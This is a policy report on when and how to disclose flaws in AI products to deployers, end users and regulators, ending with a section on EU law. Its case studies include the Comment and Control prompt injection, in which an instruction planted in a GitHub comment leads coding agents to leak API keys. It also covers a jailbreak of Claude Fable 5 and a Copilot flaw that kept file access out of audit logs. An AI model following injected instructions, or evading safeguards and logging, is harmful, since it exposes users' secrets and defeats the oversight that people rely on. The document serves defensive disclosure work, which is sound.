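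With p at 1%, the chance of a leak is about 39.5%. A leak could help someone harm a patient by using the bad layout on purpose, but few people would do this, so suppose that a leak adds 0.5 reactions. The expected harm is then about 0.2 reactions, compared with the 3 that warning the firms would avoid. Secrecy would be better only if a leak caused more than 7.6 reactions, and a leak might even help by alerting hospitals that weren't on the list. The researcher should tell the firms as soon as there is good evidence of the flaw.

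The result is different for a dangerous jailbreak. Suppose that warning 50 deployers again prevents 3 serious injuries, but that a leaked prompt would cause 100. The expected harm from a leak is then 39.5 injuries, far more than the 3 prevented, so the warning is not worth sending. If the notice omits the prompt and names only the model and the kind of request to block, a leak might cause 5 injuries, and the expected harm falls to about 2. That is slightly less than the 3 prevented, so the shorter notice is worth sending.

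H is very uncertain for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, where a small chance of an enormous disaster may dominate the calculation. People who disagree about early warning often assume different values of H, because some are thinking of missing allergies and others of weapons. The sender can usually reduce H by removing details from the warning, which is easier than finding recipients who never leak.

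### Lists of companies that hear first

Some open-source projects already warn selected companies about a vulnerability before publishing it, using a read-only mailing list that OpenSSF calls an embargo list. OpenSSF thinks a list is probably appropriate when the software is offered by companies as a managed service or is critical to infrastructure that could expose users. Most other projects probably don't need one, because a list takes careful administration and delays publication.

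The list is meant to protect people who depend on someone else to update their systems. OpenSSF says projects shouldn't use it to avoid bad publicity or to favour prominent users. The notice goes out between 1 and 30 working days before publication, depending on the severity of the vulnerability and how long recipients need. It describes the vulnerability and gives the affected versions, the publication date and how the patch will arrive. Projects should also consider their recipients' calendars, since a retailer can do little during the US Black Friday sales.

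The membership rules differ between projects. OpenSSL is the encryption library from the earlier example. Xen lets one physical computer run many virtual ones, and some cloud companies use it to separate their customers. vLLM is closer to foundation models because companies use it to run open-weight models on their own servers.

| Project | Who can hear early | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Makers of general-purpose operating systems that include it, for serious vulnerabilities | A few days |
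| Xen | Public hosting companies, large organisations that use Xen, vendors of Xen-based systems, and operating system distributors | About two weeks |
| vLLM | Organisations that ship or use it and have a substantial deployment, an established security team, or a record of contributing to the project | A few days |

OpenSSL and vLLM may both stop giving advance notice to a company that leaks. In each advance notice, the Xen team tells members whether they may install the fix on public systems before publication, since the change could reveal the vulnerability.

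A large AI company could qualify for vLLM's list in several ways. The software firm in the hospital example doesn't run its own model, so it would have no reason to join, but the company hosting the model might. The list covers vulnerabilities in vLLM's code, whereas the allergy flaw is in a model's weights.

A model provider could keep a similar list for flaws in its model. The list would include hosting platforms, because there are few of them and each can sometimes protect thousands of products with one filter, as Cloudflare did for its customers. But hosts lack some of the information needed to protect everyone, such as a patient's allergies, so the list would also need integrators whose products could injure people. Every organization on the list should name a contact who answers, agree to keep the notice private, and be able to carry out at least one mitigation.

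OpenSSF makes companies responsible for asking to join the advance-notification list and the project responsible for publishing the requirements. That's reasonable for cloud companies with security departments. A small medical software firm may never learn that the list exists, so the provider should invite the firm when it signs up or describes its product.

OpenSSF also quotes Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products. Project Zero observed that sharing under embargo led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. A vendor that has already protected its largest customers may feel less pressure to finish the fix for the rest, which is another reason to set the publication date before sending the first warning.

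### Announcing that a report exists

Project Zero has tried an approach that doesn't require a list. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), it announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it publishes which vendor received the report, which product is affected, when Project Zero sent the report, and when its 90-day deadline expires. It withholds the technical details and any code that could help an attacker.

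The policy is meant to help downstream firms. Project Zero found that upstream vendors often had a fix ready long before downstream firms delivered it to their users. With an early announcement, a phone manufacturer can see that a fix for one of its components is probably coming, contact the vendor, and assign engineers to install it. Every firm gets the same information at the same time, so the announcement avoids the favouritism of a private list.

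Householder and colleagues advise against teasing the public with hints, and attackers can learn from an announcement where to look. But they learn little if it names only a large product they already study. The greater danger is that journalists or customers may treat every announcement as an emergency, even though nobody outside the vendor can tell how serious the vulnerability is.

The policy would need changes for a foundation model. A phone manufacturer can prepare to install an update, but the software firm has nothing to install when the hosted model changes. A notice saying only that someone has reported a flaw in the model would also be nearly useless to the firm, which already assumes that large models have flaws. The firm could act if the notice added a sentence such as "Summaries of some medical letters may leave out safety information." An attacker could learn almost nothing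 useful about the allergy flaw from that sentence. For a jailbreak, the notice might name the kind of forbidden request, which is probably safe, without describing the trick that gets past the refusal.

### How many warnings get through

A list or a notice helps only the companies it reaches. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow started with a data set of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and tried to notify their operators automatically, using channels such as the sites' listed email addresses. Of the 35,832 reports they sent, only 2,064, or 5.8%, reached their recipients.

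About 40% of the reports that site owners read led to a repair, which is roughly 2% of all the reports. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications were still vulnerable. The notified sites did better than a control group, but the difference, though statistically significant, was very small.

CERT/CC quotes their conclusion that finding contact points is still the main challenge and that large notification campaigns will have little effect until somebody solves it. They suggested central databases of contacts or a trusted organisation to send the warnings.

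Suppose the researcher in the hospital example emailed all 50 medical software firms at addresses from their websites, with the same success rate. The warning would prevent about 0.12 allergic reactions instead of 3. The risk of a leak would also fall, since fewer people would read the message, but most of the effort would be wasted.

A model provider should be able to reach its direct customers much more reliably than a researcher can, because it has their billing contacts and can post a notice where they manage their accounts. Hosting platforms have the contacts for customers who use the model through them. A researcher who wants to warn many deployers should therefore ask the provider and the hosting platforms to send the notice, and call only the few firms whose products are most dangerous.

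### Comment and Control

Deployers sometimes get no warning even after a fix exists. Security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found a prompt injection he called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

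All three agents can run inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when someone changes or comments on a software project. The attacker writes instructions where the agent will read them, such as in a comment. The agent follows them and gives away the project's API keys or access tokens, which work like passwords for other services.

All three companies paid a bounty. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives these dates:

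| Product | Reported | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | Fix and $100 on 25 November 2025 |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 on 20 January 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | 8 February 2026 | Reopened the report, deployed a fix and paid $500 on 4 March 2026 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* gives the same figures for Anthropic and GitHub but calls Google's payment undisclosed. Both The Next Web and The Register, which interviewed Guan, report that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID. The companies therefore paid the researchers, and in at least two cases provided a fix, but didn't publicly warn their customers.

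Guan told The Register he was certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable." Pinning usually protects deployers from unexpected changes, but here it also kept them from getting the fix. A company can protect every customer of a purely hosted product by fixing it without telling anyone, but not when customers choose the version.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for some delay. Publishing the attack along with its fix in November would have given attackers a method to try on Google's and GitHub's agents, and GitHub didn't deploy its own fix until 4 March, 99 days later. But Anthropic could have told its customers to update without describing the attack. After 4 March, protecting GitHub's agent was no longer a reason for silence.

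Even without a new version, deployers could have reduced the risk by removing valuable keys from the jobs that ran the agent, or by allowing only trusted colleagues to start those jobs. With the fixes available, a public advisory would have helped far more customers than notifying a private list, and attackers would have gained little against anyone who updated.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

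In June 2026, businesses that used Claude Fable 5 lost access to it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June as a safeguarded version of a model with strong hacking skills. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from revealing. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models on Amazon Bedrock.

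*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of who told whom. The table combines that account with other reports, and all times are US Eastern.

| Date and time in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 11 June | Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
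| 11–12 June | At least five other companies also called senior officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to a source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic cut off both models for all customers |
| 30 June | The government lifted the order |
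| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

Accounts differ on how the government got involved. Sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call about something else. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon won't discuss the details. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's complaint that the 90-minute demand came without warning.

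In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers about the order and a suspected narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it called the vulnerabilities minor. It removed the models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, but said its other models weren't affected.

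Hosts and integrators passed on a shorter message. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the AWS notice. In it, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions and that customers could keep using other models "in full confidence." GitHub told Copilot users that it had suspended Fable 5 everywhere, listed the Claude models that remained, and apologised. Neither notice mentioned a jailbreak, but both directed readers to Anthropic's statement.

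Some customers had very little time to react. The developer Willison (2026) had read Anthropic's statement by 9:01 p.m. and still had access. His script sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59 p.m. it got an error message that recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A company that hadn't seen the statement could have learned that it had lost access from the same error, late on a Friday night. AWS's Bedrock page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, listed 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date, so a deployer that had checked it had no reason to prepare a replacement that week.

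An early warning about the jailbreak probably wouldn't have helped integrators much. The jailbreak request resembled ordinary work for a coding assistant, and a company like GitHub could hardly block it without also blocking customers who wanted to find flaws in their own code. Integrators needed to know that the model might become unavailable. Anthropic had more than four and a half hours between the order and the cut-off, and longer if it took the 1 p.m. call seriously. It may have held back because it still hoped to change officials' minds, and a warning would have sent customers looking for replacements they might not need. A short notice at 5:21 p.m. would have given integrators time to switch models before the end of the working day in California.

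The case also shows how much a disputed report can disrupt customers, who lost the model for about 19 days. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of line with the findings. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but outsiders can check its comparison by running the same tests.

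When Anthropic restored access, it promised to notify government officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test its new safeguards. It made no similar promise at the time to companies that build products on its models. Those companies can protect themselves from another sudden suspension by keeping a second model tested and ready, which would also help with a flaw like the missing allergy.

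## When should end users be told, and what can they do with the warning?

Even if the software firm in the hospital example hears about the allergy flaw early, it needs a few days to add its check. Until then, only the doctors and patients can prevent an allergic reaction, and someone has to warn them first. CERT/CC's *What to Do When Things Go Wrong* describes the goal of CVD as helping users make more informed decisions about protecting their systems. How much a warning helps therefore depends on which decisions the user can make.

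### What users can do

Some users can protect themselves by changing what they do. The doctor can open the referral letter. Someone who knew about Whisper Leak, the attack that lets an eavesdropper guess a chat's topic from encrypted traffic, could have avoided sensitive subjects on public Wi-Fi.

Some users can only stop using the product. Suppose a blind person uses an AI app to read medicine labels aloud, and the app sometimes gets the dose wrong. The user can't compare the reading with the label, so the only safe response is to go back to asking other people. Householder and colleagues recall that in 2004 CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to "use a different browser", and they point out that advice such as "use a different bank" would be much harder to follow. With foundation models, switching may not help, because a rival's product may share the flaw or run on the same model.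 A notice advising people to stop using a product should therefore name an alternative only if someone has tested it.

The patient never chose the product and can't see the summary or switch it off. But a patient who hears about the problem can mention the penicillin allergy again before taking any medicine. Other people in this position can only ask for a remedy afterwards. For instance, applicants whose job applications were wrongly rejected by a company's AI tool could ask a person to review them, but only if they knew an AI tool was involved.

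### Four disclosure choices

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists four options. The last column applies them to the hospital.

| Choice | What it means | What the doctors and patients learn |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Everyone who knows keeps all the information private, sometimes under an NDA | Nothing |
| Private disclosure | The vendor tells only its own customers about the flaw and the mitigation | Nothing, unless the software firm tells the hospital and the hospital tells them |
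| Limited disclosure | The public gets enough information to act, without the technical details | That summaries may omit allergies, and what to do about it |
| Full disclosure | The public gets everything, typically including a working demonstration | The same advice, plus test letters they don't need |

According to CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, disclosure should be public in most cases, but a public notice may be unnecessary if a product has few users and the vendor contacts everyone affected. Private disclosure works less well for a foundation model because the model provider's customers are mostly other companies. The provider could truthfully say it had told all its customers even if no end user, such as a doctor, had heard about the flaw.

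Full disclosure lets other researchers confirm the flaw and gives buyers more information for choosing products. Other integrators could use the test letters to check their own software. These are good reasons to publish the letters eventually, but the doctors don't need to read the letters or wait for their publication.

### A notice for the hospital

CERT/CC says the point of disclosure is to provoke some action, so a notice fails if it gives the recipient too little information to act. A notice to users should cover which product has the problem, which uses are unsafe, what to avoid or do instead, and how long the advice applies. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the electronics maker ASUS, quoted in CERT/CC's *Unresponsive Vendor*, similarly accused the company of failing to give consumers adequate notice of known risks, the steps they could take, and the available updates.

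The hospital could send its doctors this notice (the product's name and the date are invented):

> Some NoteBrief summaries of referral letters leave out the patient's allergies, so do not use them to decide on medicines. Until we confirm a fix, read the original letter and ask the patient about allergies before prescribing. We will give our next update on 1 March.

The notice doesn't describe the layout that triggers the flaw, which makes it harder for someone to cause the omission on purpose. This also keeps doctors from checking only the letters that look suspicious. The researcher tested one unusual layout, and similar ones might cause the same failure.

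CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises against teasing, which would rule out a vague announcement of "a safety issue in NoteBrief". Such an announcement would attract attention without helping any doctor. The two-sentence notice also reveals where to look for the flaw, but it gives doctors a way to protect their patients.

Patients need a different message, perhaps on a sign at reception: "Our computer summaries sometimes miss allergies, so please tell staff about yours whenever they offer you medicine." The hospital must also contact patients whose doctors relied on summaries before the notice went out, because neither message covers decisions doctors have already made.

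The notice should stay in force until someone has tested the repair, even if the supplier has already announced it. A repair on a provider's servers can stop working without the user installing anything. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents had failed to log. Microsoft repaired the logging by 5 October 2025, but Datadog later found that the tool wasn't logging two of the four consistently, and the problem remained in March 2026. The hospital should therefore rerun the test letters before withdrawing its notice.

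### Warning users before a fix exists

The best reason to tell users before a fix exists is that the flaw is already harming people. CERT/CC publishes early once attackers are using a vulnerability, and the same reasoning applies to a flaw that harms patients without an attacker.

However, CERT/CC also gives severe impact, especially on safety-critical systems, as a reason to hold back. It even suggests that withholding some reports indefinitely, until fewer vulnerable systems remain, may be prudent if exploitation could endanger lives. This makes sense for a dangerous jailbreak, but with the allergy flaw, severe harm is a reason to tell patients sooner.

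An early warning is also easier to justify when the protective step is simple. A patient can read one letter in a few minutes and mention an allergy in seconds. Advice to stop using all AI products in the hospital would need stronger evidence, because a false alarm would do much more harm.

The third reason is that the supplier has stopped responding. CERT/CC's advice already allows the reporter to publish in that case. A supplier can reduce the need for this by staying in touch. CERT/CC notes that even an acknowledgement that the supplier is working on the problem can help deployers adjust their response.

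A supplier's silence isn't enough reason on its own to warn end users, though. Suppose a chemistry tutoring product has a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon, and the supplier ignores the report. The students can't make anyone safer by changing their behaviour, and an announcement could prompt other people to look for the jailbreak. The researcher should take the problem to a coordinator or to a company that can block the jailbreak, and wait to warn the students until there is something useful to tell them.

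The hospital should probably warn users about the allergy flaw once it has good evidence that the failure is real and can suggest a simple precaution. It shouldn't wait for the model provider to agree about the cause.

### How people respond to warnings

Many people who receive a warning don't act on it. In *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) told 1,386 people about real data breaches that had exposed their passwords and recommended that they all change them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to also receive an explanation of the danger, instructions for changing the password, both, or neither (the control group).

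In the first survey, 62.6% of participants said they intended to change the password. In a follow-up, only 27.2% said they had done so. The table gives the results for each group.

| Message, in addition to the recommendation | Intended to change the password | Reported changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| The danger | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| The danger and instructions | 62.3% | 31.1% |

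Describing the danger and giving instructions led to about 84 more reported password changes per 1,000 people than the plain recommendation. The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but a test across all four groups was not, and the results are self-reported. Still, including both elements takes almost no effort, and the hospital notice includes both.

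Some inaction was reasonable. The breaches were about five years old on average, and 74% of participants considered the affected account unimportant. Others couldn't find an account or never received the password reset email. Zou and colleagues also cite earlier studies of breached passwords that found similarly low rates of password changes. In one, 26% of warnings led to a new password. In another, 33% of affected users changed their passwords, but only 13% did so within three months of the announcement.

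Doctors would probably take a warning about their patients more seriously than most people take a warning about an old gaming account. But people only have to change a password once, while a doctor has to check the letter for every summary. If doctors followed the notice only 31% of the time, they would catch about 31 of every 100 missing allergies. If half the patients (an invented figure) also mentioned their allergies, independently of what the doctor did, about 34 of the 100 would still go unnoticed. Telling patients as well as doctors would therefore halve the number missed, but the software firm would still need to add its check.

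Repetition makes warnings less effective. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. People who get used to ignoring warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. In another study the paper cites, 53% of participants clicked past security warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords. Changing a warning's appearance can slow the decline in people's response.

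People may also dismiss a warning because they misunderstand what it means or how the system works, an explanation that *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) attributes to some researchers. A doctor who reads that "the model may produce incomplete outputs" might not realise that a patient's allergies could be missing.

Many AI products already carry a permanent reminder that they can make mistakes, so another general caution would probably achieve little. More specific warnings may not be enough either. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension with 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. A second AI model checked each answer. If it found a problem, such as overconfidence or a possible hallucination, users saw a small label below the answer and could click it for an explanation. Nearly all users reported greater awareness of potential harms,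 but this didn't necessarily lead to a clear change in behaviour.

When the danger is serious, it may be better to change what the product lets people do. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a service that checks home devices for infections, cites a survey of 17 people with infected devices, of whom only four could complete every step of the repair. By contrast, a large share of users repaired their devices when a notification campaign quarantined them. NoteBrief could similarly withhold a summary until the doctor had opened the original letter. Doctors could open the letter without reading it, and busy ones would resent the delay, but they would be less likely to forget the letter altogether.

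### Who should send the warning

The researcher can write a clear warning but rarely knows who uses the product. Once the model provider has investigated, it understands the flaw best, but it may not know the hospital exists. The software firm knows its hospitals and can put a message on every doctor's screen, but only the hospital can contact the patients.

The companies best placed to reach users also have reasons to stay silent. A notice may bring complaints, cancelled contracts or lawsuits, and it makes the company look responsible for someone else's model. The company may also think another company is responsible for the problem.

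Web hosting is a useful comparison. For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting providers and web agencies in 11 countries about the vulnerability reports they receive. Almost all said they would remove phishing pages or other malicious content and tell the affected customer. But they generally treated an unexploited vulnerability in a customer's website as the customer's problem. Hosting fees were too low to pay for much help, and one interviewee's unit had about 50 people for hundreds of thousands of clients. Several thought that under unmanaged contracts they only had to pass on the report. Some staff also worried that changing a customer's site would make them legally responsible for it.

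A company that resells a cheap AI chatbot might behave in much the same way. The comparison fits a hospital less well, because a hospital has a much closer duty to its patients. A warning to a reluctant company may work best if it starts with the harm that is already happening, because the hosting staff were most willing to act when they saw evidence of such harm.

Makers of physical products deal with the same problem by keeping records before anything goes wrong. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can order the makers of certain medical devices, such as implanted pacemakers, to track each one to the patient. If the maker finds a defect, it can use the serial numbers to identify who needs a warning. A recall can also mean correcting the device where it is or issuing new instructions, which is closer to a mitigation than returning the product is.

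Once someone has copied an AI summary into a patient's record, nothing may show which model wrote it. The software firm could solve this by storing the model version and date with every summary. The model provider would then announce which versions were faulty, the firm would tell the hospital which summaries came from them, and the hospital would contact the patients. Each organisation would need to know only the next one in the chain, so the model provider wouldn't need a list of patients.

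The hospital should send the notice under its own name, since doctors and patients know it and can ask it questions. The software firm should supply the wording and display the same warning in NoteBrief. They should agree on a deadline, after which a coordinator or the researcher can publish the notice if the hospital hasn't.

### Missing records in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI product that answers questions about a company's documents. It made the fix on its own servers and, according to the man who reported the flaw, decided not to tell customers. When Copilot opens a file for an employee, an audit log should record the access so that the company can later check who has seen what. Because of the flaw, the log sometimes had no entry. An employee could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by accident.

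The German technology site Heise names the finder as Korman in *AI assistant*. He discovered the flaw on 4 July while testing a feature for his company, which sells security training and monitoring. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he writes that he reported it immediately. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. It wouldn't assign a CVE ID, because customers didn't have to update anything. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

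Customers had nothing to install, but they did have something to check. If they had known, they could have:

- marked the logs from before 18 August as possibly incomplete;
- reopened investigations in which they had treated a missing entry as proof that nobody opened a file;
- looked for other evidence of access to their most sensitive files;
- told auditors, or lawyers in a dispute, that the log might be unreliable.

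They couldn't have known exactly how far back to look. Michael Bargury of the AI security company Zenity had pointed out the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so the logs may have been unreliable for at least a year. Employees and patients whose files someone might have read were even less likely to find out, since their employer or hospital would have had to hear first.

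Before the repair, Microsoft had a good reason to keep quiet, because a public warning could have shown dishonest employees how to keep Copilot's file access out of the logs. A private notice to administrators would have been less risky and would have let them keep Copilot away from sensitive files. After the repair, Microsoft could have said that older logs might omit some of Copilot's file access, without explaining how to cause the omissions. When a provider installs a fix itself, silence doesn't reduce the number of people who get it, which is the usual objection to silent fixes, but customers may still be relying on records from before the repair.

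The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident but notes that nobody had described a specific harmful event. This is only mildly reassuring, because customers would have used the missing log entries to detect such an event.

Microsoft has since given a public identifier, CVE-2026-42824, to a Copilot flaw that it fixed on its own servers. The flaw could have let attackers steal company data after a single click, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*. Customers didn't have to act on that one either. Severity appears to explain the difference. Windows Report calls SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft told Korman that his flaw was only "important" and therefore wouldn't get a CVE ID. But customers can't tell from a severity rating whether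 they need to recheck old records. The hospital would face the same problem if the model provider quietly corrected its model in March, because the summaries from February would still be missing patients' allergies.

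## What does the law require each party to tell the next?

CERT/CC's advice on disclosure is voluntary. Several laws in the European Union and the United States do require companies to report flaws or incidents, but mostly to a government office or the supplier of the faulty part. Some of the most relevant duties won't apply until 2027 or 2028.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software products on the EU market, whether or not they contain AI. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, the organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. For a product built on a foundation model, the manufacturer is usually the integrator.

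Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. It must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product and share any fix it has written for the component with the component's maker. The duty applies even if no attacker has used the vulnerability.

The European Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers should use the component maker's own disclosure channel if it has one. They don't have to report a vulnerability if they can confirm that the maker already knows about it, or if nobody maintains the component. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives 11 December 2027 as the date most of the act's obligations take effect. Article 13(6) is among them, so it is not yet in force as of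 December 2026.

Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. It covers actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must notify a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. Suppose the maker of an installed code editor concludes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using prompt injection against the editor's AI assistant. It then has three deadlines:

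1. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must describe the general nature of the vulnerability and the attack, and what users can do.
3. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available.

A mitigation is enough to start the 14 days, so the editor's maker can't delay its final report until the model provider retrains the model.

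The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Article 14 doesn't set a deadline in hours for this notice. If the manufacturer doesn't send it in good time, the CSIRT may inform users itself. The same duties to notify authorities and users apply to severe security incidents, though the final report is due on a different schedule.

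A researcher's email doesn't necessarily start the 24 hours. The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 says that a manufacturer should assess such a report immediately, and becomes "aware" once it is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the vulnerability. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that this knowledge can also come from a customer complaint or the news. The reporting platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act. The researcher's dated email could therefore matter in a later dispute.

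Article 14 would not have required the companies in the Comment and Control case to warn their customers based on the researchers' findings alone, because a demonstration by researchers is not malicious exploitation.

Shared components leave another gap. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer must notify the authorities of a flaw in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If fifty products share a component and attackers exploit its flaw in one of them, only that product's maker has to report it, although the other 49 may also be vulnerable.

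### Whether a hosted model counts as a component

The act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into a larger system. A library clearly qualifies, but a hosted model never leaves its provider's servers. The final guidance says that software isn't a product under the act if it runs remotely and users merely access it. So the act normally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only in a web browser, and it probably doesn't cover a model offered only through an API.

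Different rules apply when an installed product depends on the model. Remote processing counts as part of a product if the product would lose a function without it, and if the manufacturer either designed the software or was responsible for its design. Under the Commission's draft, "responsible" means that the manufacturer had the software built solely for itself and owns it rather than licensing it. A general-purpose model that thousands of firms license fails that test, and a slightly modified version would too.

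The closest example in the draft is a banking app with a customer support chat that another company wrote and runs. The chat isn't legally part of the app, but the bank should treat it like a third-party component. The bank has to assess the risks, check the supplier's security and protect its own app, for example by validating what comes through the chat. By the same reasoning, the maker of an installed product would have to protect its users from security flaws in a hosted model, even though it can't repair the model.

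It is less clear whether the integrator must report such a flaw to the model provider. For hosted services, the draft calls for checks similar to those manufacturers must make on components under Article 13(5), but its explanation omits the reporting duty in Article 13(6). An integrator should report the flaw anyway, since doing so takes little effort.

The act doesn't seem to require the provider of a hosted model to warn integrators, because its service isn't a product. The draft instead encourages manufacturers to make sure cloud suppliers tell them about changes, and suggests putting promises about handling vulnerabilities into service agreements. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small medical software firm probably has to accept the provider's standard contract.

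Hosting platforms have separate duties under the EU's NIS 2 Directive, which requires the larger cloud companies to report significant security incidents to the authorities and, where appropriate, to their customers. This duty would cover a break-in at the platform, but it is very unlikely to cover a model that misreads a letter.

An open-weight model looks more like a software library, because the integrator downloads it. If its maker releases it as free and open-source software and earns nothing from it, the maker has no manufacturer's duties. From December 2027, an integrator that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must still report it upstream. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as software, because the act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses.

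### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act contains the main duty that model providers owe to firms building on their models. A provider must give those firms documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep it up to date. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

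If a model drops allergies from some medical letters, a medical software firm needs to understand that limitation, so there is a good argument that the documentation should mention it. But Article 53 doesn't require an alert or set a deadline for adding newly discovered flaws, so a provider could add the flaw to a document that the firm read once, a year earlier. The hospital isn't entitled to the documentation, because it uses the finished product and doesn't integrate the model.

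Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to someone's health. This duty is also in force, but it doesn't require the provider to tell other firms that use the model.

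The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with these articles. Providers that sign its safety chapter agree to make it easier for downstream firms, users and other outsiders to report serious incidents. They also agree to deadlines for reporting to the AI Office, such as 10 days after learning of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. Under the transparency chapter, a provider should normally answer a downstream firm's request for further information within 14 days. But the firm has to know what to ask, and the code doesn't commit the provider to warn every integrator when a researcher reports a flaw.

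The code does help some researchers publish. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. This is far less restrictive than the confidentiality terms of some bug bounties. But the promise covers evaluators who test models for systemic risk, so someone studying referral letters might not qualify.

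The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, or because it serves a purpose listed in the act, such as employment decisions or credit scoring.

If using a high-risk system may endanger people, Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. In the hospital example, the provider is the software firm, so the hospital would inform that firm and not the maker of the model.

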